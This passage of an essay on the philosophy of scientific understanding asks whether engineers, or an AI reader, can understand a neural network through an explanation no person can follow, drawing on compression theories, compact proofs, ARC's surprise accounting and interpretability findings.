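Like the engineers who failed de Regt's test, she can't foresee an answer. Her problem is more than a delay, because people who grasp a dependence use it even when nobody has asked a question. For example, an electrician who walks past a socket with scorch marks stops to look at it.

She is also badly placed to choose her questions. Suppose the network has a thousand parts, and two of them stop it from giving out private addresses, though either is enough by itself. If the engineer asks what removing each part on its own would do, she will correctly learn each time that nothing would change. She might easily conclude that no part of the network is responsible for protecting addresses. To find the two parts by testing pairs, she might have to try all 499,500.

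An engineer who suspected that one part was backing up another could find both with about twenty questions. She would ask what would happen without parts 1 to 500, then halve the search each time until she found the smallest group of parts, counting from part 1, whose removal let an address through. The highest-numbered part in that group must be one of the two. With that part removed, she could find the other in the same way. This assumes that removing so many parts does not disturb anything else that matters here. Both engineers have the same program and get only correct answers, but the second knows what to ask because she has an idea about how the network might be organised.

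By the end, the second engineer also understands something. She can now predict, without the program, that removing either part alone will be harmless but removing both will not. Stuart argues that AI can increase people's practical understanding if they use it to improve their own skills. A what-if machine could teach people a good deal in this way if they have ideas to test on it.

She can't usefully ask some questions. If the account relies on concepts that people lack, the program might label one of them "group 7". She can type in a question about what would happen if group 7 were absent and get a correct number back. But she won't know what she has asked, so she learns only that something she can't identify makes a difference of a certain size.

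Third, she can't notice when a reply is wrong. The program never makes a mistake, but it answers the question she typed, which may not be the one she had in mind. If someone who wants 207 + 86 presses the multiplication key by accident, the calculator will show 17,802. They will realise at once that something has gone wrong if they grasp addition, but otherwise they will write the number down. Similarly, an engineer who leaves a "not" out of a question in a formal language won't notice the slip in the reply, and it could end up in a safety report.

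More software could make up for each of these failings. A second program could suggest informative questions, and a third could warn the engineer when a question probably isn't the one she meant. She and her programs would then more plausibly count as a single thinker that understands the network. But she would have less and less to do, until she only read out the replies. Adding programs therefore strengthens the case that the whole system understands while weakening the case that she does. Even if the extended-mind reply is right, it shows only that the whole system understands the network, not that the engineer grasps it herself.

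### Who can grasp a dependence

Grasping a dependence requires being able to work out what would follow from a change, without being told each result separately. This requirement is not limited to humans. The program works out the answers to what-if questions about the network that nobody has asked before. If grasping is just this ability, the program grasps more about the network than any of the engineers do.

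But Grimm also describes grasping as a kind of seeing with the mind. He takes the idea from philosophers such as Laurence BonJour, who credit people with rational insight into truths that could not have been otherwise. It's much less clear how to tell whether a program has this insight. Hills's abilities are easier to test for. A program that only answers what-if questions has shown that it can reason from causes to effects, in the original case and in similar ones, but it has not yet produced a reason for a failure or explained one. Wilkenfeld requires a *mental* representation, by which he means little more than a structure with content that a mind can transform, though this still requires a mind.

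On this view, people may still understand a network to some degree, because they can grasp some of its dependences without an account of the rest. Finnur Dellsén argues in *Beyond explanation* that a person understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of how it depends on other things and how they depend on it. Her understanding improves as the model becomes more accurate and comprehensive. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, regard this general approach as well established for understanding whole subjects, though they doubt that Dellsén's version is adequate to scientific practice.

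Dellsén wants his theory to allow for understanding without an explanation. Kelp discusses an example of this from Peter Lipton. Galileo imagined tying a light weight to a heavy one. If heavier things fell faster, the light weight should slow the heavy one down, but the two together are heavier still and so should fall faster than either. The contradiction shows that how fast things fall can't depend on their weight. Lipton thinks a person who follows the argument understands why it doesn't, even though the argument doesn't explain it directly.

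Similar arguments can be made about networks. Some simple language networks first add up the numbers that represent the words of a sentence, and then use only the total. Word order does not affect the total, so anyone can see that such a network must treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, and that further training cannot change this as long as the first step stays the same. A person who sees this could answer many what-if questions about word order without running a program or knowing any of the weights.

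## Scoring an explanation without a reader

With one short fact about word order, a person can answer a great many questions about such a network. Wilkenfeld (2019) proposed in *Understanding as Compression* that all understanding works this way. On this theory, people who understand a proof, a painting or a friend keep a small amount of information in mind and can produce a great deal more from it.

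Compressing information means using its regularities to store it in less space. To store a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, one needs only the rule and the first digit. A standard measure of compression is the minimum description length, which adds the length of the rule to the length of whatever else one needs to recover the data. If the digits broke the pattern in three places, the description would have to include those places too.

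Wilkenfeld's first examples come from logic. Students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that he doesn't know by heart, but he can rebuild it from a few rules and strategies. In graduate school, he knew a student who memorised an entire proof that a logical system was sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The student would have been lost if he had forgotten one trivial step in the middle.

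Under Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. The compression is therefore relative to a person, who must be able to unpack it, and to a context, which determines what kind of information counts. For example, knowing which fonts a logic textbook uses doesn't usually count as understanding logic. Wilkenfeld accepts that grasping a dependence, as Grimm describes it, is typically a good way to compress, because one connection can replace a long list of results. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) combines the two ideas by suggesting that the content of understanding is a graph, a set of points joined by links, that a person can compress.

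The engineers in the test case understand little by Wilkenfeld's definition. He says that people who only know which button makes a program produce extensive predictions don't understand much. He also argues that a representation too complicated for a person's mind can't be what we mean when we say that this person understands.

If we remove the person and the context from Wilkenfeld's definition, however, only lengths remain, and a program can measure those. A score based on these lengths would help the engineers, who still need a test that distinguishes an explanation of their network from other true accounts of it.

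### Shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked at the length of proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks got 99.92 percent of the roughly 17 million possible inputs right.

The researchers found that the networks do this using attention, a step in a transformer that gives each number in the input a weight. In these networks, raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so a 50 gets roughly 40 times the weight of a 47. The network then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

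Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 strategies for proving that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. The most obvious is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. At the other extreme, proving that a network is at least 0 percent accurate requires no computation.

An intermediate strategy uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a network of this design gets [12, 12, 50, 7] and [30, 30, 50, 7] right, along with a few similar inputs, it must also get [12, 30, 50, 7] right. The proof therefore only has to cover inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes about four million times less work than testing every input and still guarantees an accuracy of 95 percent.

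Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. But the explanation is only approximately true of the network, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The guarantee therefore gets weaker, as these averages over the 151 networks show:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
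|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| How attention averages its inputs | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| The attention pattern as well | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, with cruder handling of errors | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much they did not understand. It counts the numbers someone would still have to fill in by observation even if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were correct. With no explanation, that is one score for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 17 million inputs, or about a billion numbers.

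Proofs that left fewer quantities unexplained tended to be shorter. The parts that the researchers couldn't shorten were parts they didn't understand, such as exactly how the network copies. The guarantees in the last two rows differ because the better proof uses a trick for adding two quantities when one of them hardly varies. The researchers knew from their explanation where to apply the trick, so the explanation improved the guarantee even though it didn't save any work. For some of the short proofs, the guarantee was also tighter for networks that fitted the simple description of attention more closely.

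This is decent evidence that understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible, but it comes from a toy task. The researchers explained the network before they wrote the proofs, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. Some of them have since sought similar guarantees for networks that do modular addition and combine rearrangements. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chun Hei Yip and colleagues found that part of an addition network approximates an integral. Yip's group used this to bound the network's error in linear time, so doubling the size of the problem only doubles the work.

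The proof that tries every input is beyond dispute, but it explains nothing. A person who read all 17 million results would learn that the network almost always picks the largest number, but not how. In Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' set-up, a verifying program receives a network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. When the program tries every input, the explanation it receives is empty. The guarantee must also hold even if the explanation is false, so a valid guarantee doesn't show that the explanation was true or that there was one. In the test case, then, the engineers' file could pass the program's check and still be mostly a record of runs. To rule that out, the engineers would have to know how much work the explanation saved.

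Proof length has a serious drawback as a measure for large networks, because a network could have an excellent explanation and still have no short proof. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of several tables of weights with a simpler one. Each replacement introduced only a small error, but their worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

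### Counting surprise

ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks provable guarantees for large networks are unrealistic for this reason. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes another explanation of the same max-of-four network. This explanation estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst about them, and it comes much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs do. Because this estimate is not proven, ARC needed another way to measure how good an explanation is.

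Surprise accounting scores an explanation in bits. Correctly calling one toss of a fair coin is one bit of surprise, and calling ten in a row is ten bits. An explanation's total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once one has it. One can't get a good score just by assuming whatever the explanation needs, because every assumption adds to the surprise in the explanation.

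ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The same eight inputs go into the top and bottom halves of the circuit. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and one final gate combines the two results. The arrangement looks random, but the output seems to be TRUE whatever the inputs are.

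There are 2⁸, or 256, possible inputs, and the output for each could have been TRUE or FALSE. Without an explanation, seeing TRUE every time is as surprising as calling 256 coin tosses correctly, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so specifying this takes one bit. Given random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each TRUE then contributes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. Over 256 inputs that comes to 106.25 bits, and adding the bit for the explanation gives a total of about 107.25.

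The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each place in the top half where a NOT could go has a matching place in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT, and in later layers either both do or neither does. As a result, matching signals in the two halves tend to be opposites. This correlation halves with each layer because the explanation does not yet cover which gates are ANDs and which are ORs. By the final gate, it is only −1/8, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75 percent to about 78. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair, and the earlier bit brings the explanation to 16. The remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits, for a total of about 107.17.

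Finally, wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Specifying this takes another seven bits, one for each pair of gates. It now follows from De Morgan's laws (for instance, "not (A and B)" is the same as "not A or not B") that the bottom half computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits. ARC's author made the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying it in negated form, so there should be no other structure to find, barring a coincidence.

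Noticing the pattern of the NOT gates improved the score by less than a tenth of a bit. Most people would say that noticing it gets you halfway to the solution, since the last step depends on it. So the score is a poor measure of a person's progress, although the complete explanation clearly scores better than the others.

ARC also uses surprise accounting to decide when a list of facts is enough. If a network has memorised that "Obama" follows "Barack", its explanation may just record this, unless another explanation has a lower total surprise. Matolcsi doubted that this kind of scoring rule would cover a hidden plan to deceive.

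### Ten parameters, and then 432

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) uses the score to define "full understanding" of a network, which requires the total surprise of the mechanistic estimate to be as low as the amount of optimization, also in bits, used to select the network. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks takes ten bits of optimization, because each network has one chance in 1,024 of being the best. Training also makes a network unusual by some number of bits, and a full explanation accounts for the network with no more than that many bits of coincidence.

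AlgZoo is a collection of very small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on those that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest. The smallest network in its case study has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller number. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

The network scores each of the two positions and picks the one with the higher score. ARC showed that the difference between the scores is always a positive coefficient times the first number, minus another positive coefficient times the second. The coefficients depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls into. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that makes the answer right. In the other two, the coefficients have to be equal for the answer to be right every time, and they are equal only to within about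 one part in 2,048. This mismatch causes the errors, and its size determines how often they occur.

ARC used 14 bits to check the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, and another four bits to compare the coefficients in the first four regions. The two near-equalities were coincidences of about 11 bits each, which brought the total to about 40. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization that selected the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients almost equal. But ARC didn't measure the optimization separately, so even for a network this small, its claim to full understanding depends partly on judgement.

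The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. It believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the previous one.

ARC has failed with a network of 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The network has too many regions to go through one by one. ARC found out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others calculate what the largest number would be without one position. This helps find the second largest number, because the maximum only drops when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second largest. ARC used the idea to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99 percent.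 But most of the other 11 neurons in the original network have denser connections, and ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate that network's accuracy well. The matching sampling principle only requires an estimate as good as sampling gives. ARC would consider even that a major breakthrough, and it expects full understanding to be harder still.

ARC invited others to try. Martin Keane found that the numbers the network carries from one step to the next form a spiral, and the angle along the spiral encodes a position. A correction about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. Keane called an early description of the circuit lengthy, with "a fair amount of hand waving". A later calculation required 90 tables, one for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy, and Keane wasn't sure it was what ARC had asked for.

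### Zip files and training recipes

The standard objection to measuring understanding by compression is that a zip file of a novel holds the full text in perhaps a third of the space, but nobody can learn the plot by looking at it. Wilkenfeld can reply that only compression a person can use counts as understanding. He says, for example, that storing a proof by means of repeated strings of symbols is fine for a computer but isn't a method people would use. A score without a reader can't rely on this reply, because the reply depends on what a person can use.

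Surprise accounting treats the zip file differently, because it doesn't reward a file just for being small. ARC wants to explain a fact about what the network does, such as its accuracy. Unzipping a compressed copy of the weights only gives the engineers the weights again, so the accuracy is as surprising as before.

Winer, at the Alignment Research Center, gives a more extreme example. AlphaZero learned to play board games without any examples of human play. In principle, then, a short program containing the rules of the games and the training method, plus the random numbers used in training, describes the whole network. This could be the best compression of AlphaZero anyone will ever find, but to learn anything about its play from the program, one would have to train the network again. The shortest explanation is therefore not enough even for a computer to use, and Winer suggests that a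 useful description might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

The account in the test case is as long as the network's weights, but it could still be a compression, depending on what it is compared with. Gross and colleagues measure a proof by the record of the calculation it requires. By that standard, the explanation should be shorter than the record of running the network on every input. Their max-of-four network has 8,320 weights, while trying every input takes 140 trillion operations. An explanation as long as the weights would be tiny by comparison if it replaced most of those operations, though a plain copy of the weights doesn't replace any of the operations.

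I think this is the right baseline for the test case, and it favours the engineers' account. A trillion-symbol explanation could greatly compress everything the network would do, but it might still fall well short of full understanding in ARC's sense. ARC treats the number of bits in the weights as an upper limit on the optimization that produced them, and training may have used far less optimization than that. If so, and if each symbol in the account is a separate assumption, a much better explanation probably exists.

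### The reader inside the score

A score in bits of surprise also depends on who is surprised. A complete description of ARC's circuit takes only 45 bits, one for each of the 15 AND and OR gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT could go. These 45 bits imply that the output is always TRUE. A being that saw all the consequences of a description at once would find nothing surprising about the outputs, so a plain copy of the circuit would score 45, much better than the 107.17 for the pattern of NOT gates.

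ARC's figure of 256 bits therefore assumes an observer who can see the whole circuit and still not know what it will output. Winer describes such an observer when he explains that by subjective probability he means the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. The score depends on what this imaginary observer can work out without help, though it doesn't require a human reader.

The reader is also good at mathematics. De Morgan's laws add nothing to the score in the circuit example, and in AlgZoo, ARC doesn't count any deduction that is independent of the network's parameters. This makes sense if the goal is to count coincidences in the network, since a theorem isn't a coincidence. But a theorem with a thousand-page proof would presumably add nothing either. A program that searched for the explanation with the lowest score wouldn't be penalized for using such theorems, and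 the explanation it found might be much harder for people to follow than one that scored a few bits higher.

A description's length also depends on its language. Wilkenfeld says that the choice of language matters little if the language is expressive enough and there is enough data. The usual argument is that a program of fixed length can translate one general-purpose language into another, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages can't differ by more than the translator's length. A million-symbol translator hardly changes the total for a trillion-symbol account. One could invent a language with a single symbol for the whole account, but the translator would then have to contain the account. The argument doesn't help with ARC's small examples, because any translator would be far longer than 40 bits. The totals for these examples depend on conventions, such as counting one bit for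 a parameter's sign because plus and minus seem equally likely beforehand.

The choice of language can greatly affect how well people understand an explanation, even when it barely affects the length. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". "Not A" becomes "not both A and A", and "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)". Wilkenfeld cites Paul Humphreys's argument that logic in this form is more unified but much less helpful for understanding. The student who had to memorise his soundness proof was working with this system.

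### What the score is a score of

ARC says that surprise accounting can quantify "the amount of understanding encapsulated by a heuristic explanation", but an explanation's score doesn't depend on who has it. If a logician and a child who has never heard of an OR gate each have a copy of the explanation of the circuit, both copies total 23 bits, but only the logician understands why the output is always TRUE. On Wilkenfeld's theory, this is because only the logician can unpack the explanation.

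A person can also understand something and get hardly any credit for it. Keane can say what the spiral in the 432-parameter network is for, and could probably predict some of the network's mistakes, but it isn't clear that Keane produced the estimate ARC would need to score the explanation. ARC likewise says that its own work on that network gave it some understanding, but that its explanation is incomplete.

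The score is better seen as a measure of how good an explanation is, and so of how much there is in it to understand. It therefore gives the engineers the test they lacked for telling an explanation from a copy of the weights or a record of runs. If the account's total score were close to the amount of optimization that went into the network, they would have good reason to think that it was an explanation and that nobody would find a much better one. But they wouldn't understand the network just from knowing the score. If a trustworthy physicist told the boy with Susan's sealed envelope that the note inside was correct and was the best explanation anyone could give of why the sky is blue, he would have an excellent reason to open the envelope, but he wouldn't know why the sky is blue until he read the note.

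## Whether the one who understands can be a machine

A machine might understand the account even if no person can. The knower in Khalifa's theory and the scientist in de Regt's don't have to be human, and neither does someone who can work out what follows from a change. Suppose the engineers in the test case give their account to an AI model that is fluent in its formal language. The AI model can tell whether longer questions will make the network fail more often before anyone calculates the new rate. It can also give reasons for particular failures, though in terms the engineers don't understand. This is much more than the original program does, which is only to check the account and calculate from it. If the AI model understands the network, then the account is intelligible, though not to people.

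### Moving people from the centre

Philosophers of knowledge have nearly always written about human knowledge. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) argues that they can no longer write only about that, because the best authorities in a growing number of sciences are not human. People therefore have to understand and evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament."

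Humphreys's central concept is epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they don't then know everything about it that is relevant to knowledge, such as the steps that justify its result. It is *essentially* opaque to them if a being of their kind could never know all of this. Most computer simulations are opaque to people because they involve too many steps, done too fast, for any person or group to follow. The calculation of the failure rate from a trillion parameters is essentially opaque to the engineers for the same reason. But he defines opacity relative to an agent, so the calculation need not be opaque to a machine.

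Humphreys also distinguishes two ways of doing science with computers. In the hybrid scenario, machines do part of the work and people do the rest, so theories and models have to suit both. In the automated scenario, machines do everything, and a philosopher of science can ignore the limits of human minds. He finds automated science more interesting but writes about the hybrid kind, which he expected to prevail in the near term. The test case has elements of both, since the account suits only machines but people chose the question and will act on the answer.

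In a review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Thagard explains that Humphreys compares computers with scientific instruments, since computers extend people's mathematical abilities as telescopes extend their sight. This is a good argument that machines belong in a theory of knowledge, but it doesn't show that they can understand anything. Thagard suspects that the book underestimates the importance of explanation compared with prediction.

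People can rely on an opaque process without understanding it. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, describe computational reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. Signs of reliability include a good track record and successful tests of the software. By this standard, the engineers may well be justified in believing their failure rate.

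A machine that goes through every step might understand no more than the woman who memorised all the weights. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in a mountain of computer tape that recorded every molecule in a glass of water.

### The teaching test

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them to understand something new. Some had used a computer as a microscope, for example to simulate how the coronavirus's spike protein moves. Others had used it for inspiration, making sense of a surprising result it had produced. In both roles, people do the understanding. In a third possible role, "agent of understanding", the machine would itself understand, but Krenn and colleagues found no examples of this at the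 time.

They propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that a machine has gained scientific understanding. The first adapts de Regt's test of intelligibility. The machine must be able to recognise characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context. This condition is awkward to apply to a computer, which does everything by computation, but one can take it to mean that the machine reaches its conclusion with far less work than the full calculation would take. On that reading, the AI reader passes, while the original program fails because it recalculates the failure rate for every question.

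The second condition is that the machine can transfer its understanding to a human expert. Krenn and colleagues turn this into a test. A teacher, which may be a machine, explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A human referee then questions the two separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher understands the theory.

Krenn and colleagues believe that a machine that understands something will always be able to pass this test, even if its understanding is far beyond what experts know today. If they're right, a person could eventually follow any account that a machine understands, and the AI reader either could teach the engineers or doesn't understand the network. However, they give little argument for this beyond their hopes for better ways for people and computers to interact. It doesn't follow from their conditions, which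 are only sufficient for understanding. A physicist who can't explain quantum mechanics to a ten-year-old may still understand it, and a sufficiently advanced machine might likewise be unable to explain what it understands to an expert.

In a footnote, Krenn and colleagues say that the student and the referee could in principle be machines too, and that they chose people to keep the test simple. But if all three were copies of the same AI model, they might share a mistake, and the referee would have no way of noticing it.

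Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* that the same thing can happen with people. If teacher and student are equally wrong, the referee may judge their explanations equally good, and the teacher passes. A teacher who understands the subject well can fail because the student is a bad learner. The result also depends on the referee, since Krenn and colleagues don't specify which contexts to ask about or what makes an explanation good.

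Barman and colleagues, who include de Regt, would therefore assess understanding and teaching separately, where the original test combines them. They would examine the teacher directly to find out what it understands, and examine the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, to find out how well it teaches. An AI reader could then get full marks for understanding and none for teaching. So the original test involves people only as students and examiners. It is useful because people can judge an explanation they have learned to follow, but it gives no reason to think that all understanding must take a form people can follow.

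### What a machine can do

Barman and colleagues hold that understanding is an ability, and that we should assess it in machines as we do in people, just as teachers set exams rather than inspect their pupils' brains. They see no reason why understanding couldn't come from mechanisms unlike those of the human mind, a difference that critics of language models often raise as an objection.

They propose a benchmark with three kinds of questions. What-questions test whether a system has the relevant information, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for an explanation, for instance of why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. What-if questions test whether the system can use an explanation, for instance to work out how a weight bouncing on a spring would behave if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke. The more questions a system answers correctly, the more it understands, with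 some questions counting for more than others.

The engineers could examine their AI reader in this way. They might ask what share of the failures involve dates, why the network misread one date and not another, and what would happen if users wrote the month as a word. They could mark many of the what-if answers by changing the input and running the network, provided failures are common enough to count. The why-answers are harder to mark. Barman and colleagues want experts in each field to write the questions, but here the AI reader may be the only expert. For questions that scientists can't answer yet, they suggest recording a machine's answers and marking them after people have made the discovery, but this doesn't help if people never make it.

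According to Barman and colleagues, a system that can answer what-if questions should also be able to answer why-questions. The program in the test case looks like a counterexample, since it answers what-if questions but gives no reasons. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports something similar in AI agents that could experiment freely on simulated biological systems. The agents had to find a hidden fault in an unknown regulatory network and restore the system to health. They could repair systems that they could not explain. Sometimes they had gathered enough evidence to identify the cause but did not reach the right conclusion. Being able to fix a system is therefore poor evidence of being able to explain it, and a benchmark has to test for both.

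Testing with all three kinds of questions might still miss something, because the examiner chooses the questions. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that good scientists habitually ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, even when they like a result. Current AI agents don't reliably ask this unprompted, which is a different skill from answering it on request. Neither do people without training, so this is hardly a reason to reserve understanding for humans. The habit could be added to the list of abilities to test.

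A more basic worry about benchmarks is that a system might get the answers right in the wrong way. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the time in a table of past measurements, and the other calculates the distance as half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time. The table gets 83 percent of the answers on a test right, while the formula gets only 76 percent because it ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with benchmark scores has to prefer the table. But only the formula gives an answer for times that aren't in the table. Someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities can therefore say that the test was too narrow. Other philosophers would say that the formula is better because it contains a representation of how distance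 depends on time.

De Regt himself isn't convinced that a good score would be enough. In Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), a podcast interview, he says he is "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding". The benchmark leaves out a crucial part of his theory, the requirement that whoever understands has an intelligible theory to work with. He thinks further research might show that AI systems have theories in some sense, but this requires looking inside them.

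### Evidence from inside language models

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that language models contain structures that work much like some kinds of human understanding. By understanding, Beckmann and Queloz mean what Ludwig Wittgenstein called "seeing connections", and they describe three levels of it.

At the lowest level, a model connects the many ways one thing can appear. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs and in text, whether in English or another language. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge. The feature also affects what the model does. When the researchers amplified it, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's by naming the bridge.

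A model can also keep track of a changing situation. Researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Nanda and colleagues used 64 simple classifiers, one for each square, to read the position from the model's internal signals. Earlier researchers had looked for "black" and "white" with equally simple classifiers and failed. Nanda's team looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and could read the whole board almost perfectly. When they altered the signal for a square, the model's predicted moves fitted the altered board.

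At the highest level, a model finds a principle that connects many facts. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the network that adds numbers on circles. It first memorised the sums in its training data and got most others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got nearly all of them right. Researchers tested the circle method and the rest of the network separately at various points in training, by switching off one or the other. They found that the circle method had formed gradually, and that the sudden improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers. The network had replaced a long list of answers with a short rule, much as Wilkenfeld's theory of understanding as compression would require.

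Large models are rarely this tidy. Claude's two parallel calculations for adding 36 and 59 are typical, and Beckmann and Queloz report that models often combine many rough methods, none of which would be enough alone. Even the Othello model seems to use many local rules, such as one that applies only when someone has just played on A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. Scientists usually regard an explanation with few principles as deeper. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that people need simplicity because, unlike a machine, they can't keep a thousand rules in mind at once.

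Some of this evidence is less secure than it sounds. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a debate about whether the technique researchers often use to find features like the one for the bridge reveals the model's real features. All of the evidence concerns fairly ordinary subjects, such as bridges, board games and sums, so it doesn't show that any model understands another network with a trillion weights. But it makes it hard to maintain that language models can only be enormous look-up tables, and it suggests that an AI reader might understand the account in the test case by using thousands of small rules that no person would ever think of using together. If the engineers then asked how the AI reader understands the network, they might get another account that they can't read.

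### Whether understanding has to be conscious

Some philosophers would say that the AI reader understands nothing unless it is conscious. Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, describes a person who sees no colours. She may believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but she doesn't grasp it. Bourget finds it more plausible that grasping something depends on conscious experience than that it is the ability to draw the right inferences from it. She could learn that tomatoes match fire engines and stand out against green leaves, but such facts don't seem to give her what she lacks.

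Experience may matter for other subjects too. Chen and colleagues mention that one can know the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still understand this much better after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Many people would say they understand a proof only when they feel its parts fit together. In John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. The answers are right, but Searle says the person understands none of them. A machine that only manipulates symbols would be in the same position.

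Defenders of the abilities view can reply that nobody can observe another person's experience, so people credit each other with understanding based on what they can do. This reply is better than repeating Trout's point that people often feel they understand when they don't, which shows only that the feeling isn't sufficient for understanding. Chen and colleagues add that an experience might help produce understanding without being part of it. If the peppercorn gives someone a more accurate idea of the Sun's size, a machine might get the same idea in another way.

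De Regt's interviewer on Brain Inspired brings up the philosopher David Chalmers's zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If understanding consists in abilities, as the ability view holds, the zombies understand as much as we do, a consequence that many will dislike. De Regt says he is hesitant about machines because he developed his theory with human scientists in mind.

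In the test case, the objection from consciousness is weaker than it looks in Bourget's example. The colour-blind person lacks the experience of seeing red, but the engineers have had no comparable experience of a failure rate that the AI reader has missed. A stricter philosopher could insist that grasping anything, including mathematics, requires consciousness. On that view, if the AI reader isn't conscious, nobody understands the network, because the engineers can't follow the account. But the AI reader's predictions would be just as accurate and its reasons just as correct, and it would get the same results on any test the engineers could run.

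### "It is understood" and "we understand it"

If the AI reader understands the network, the sentence "the network is understood" is true, because it doesn't specify who understands. But the engineers would still be wrong to say "we understand the network" about themselves. A patient with a rare disease is in a similar position when specialists understand the disease and she doesn't. However, she can talk to a specialist who once knew as little as she does, while no person the engineers can talk to has ever followed the explanation.

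Neither sentence seems to be true in the original test case, which had no AI reader. Humphreys's argument allows the program to be an authority on how often the network fails, but something can plausibly understand why the network fails only if it also has the abilities that Krenn, Barman and their colleagues test for.

Chen and colleagues point out that a claim about understanding should specify which system is supposed to understand, and that this system can be a group of people and machines, even if no member understands the subject alone. Science already works somewhat like this. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) holds that no single individual has scientific understanding. Probably no engineer understands every part of an airliner, but each part is understood by some engineer who could explain it to the others.

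Humphreys notes that opacity in computational science has a very different source from this division of labour. In the test case, none of the engineers has followed any part of the account. They could say "we understand the network" and include the AI reader in "we", but only in the way that football supporters say "we won" about a match they didn't play in.

The engineers could still know that the network is understood if the AI reader did well on a demanding benchmark. That would be good evidence of understanding, just as they have good evidence that the account is correct. De Regt wonders in the interview whether it matters so much if machines really understand, and suggests asking whether their output is intelligible to us. The difference would matter to a regulator. A company could truthfully report that its network is well understood even if its employees could answer questions about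 the report only by asking the AI reader and passing on replies they couldn't follow.

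## Whether people could learn to read the account

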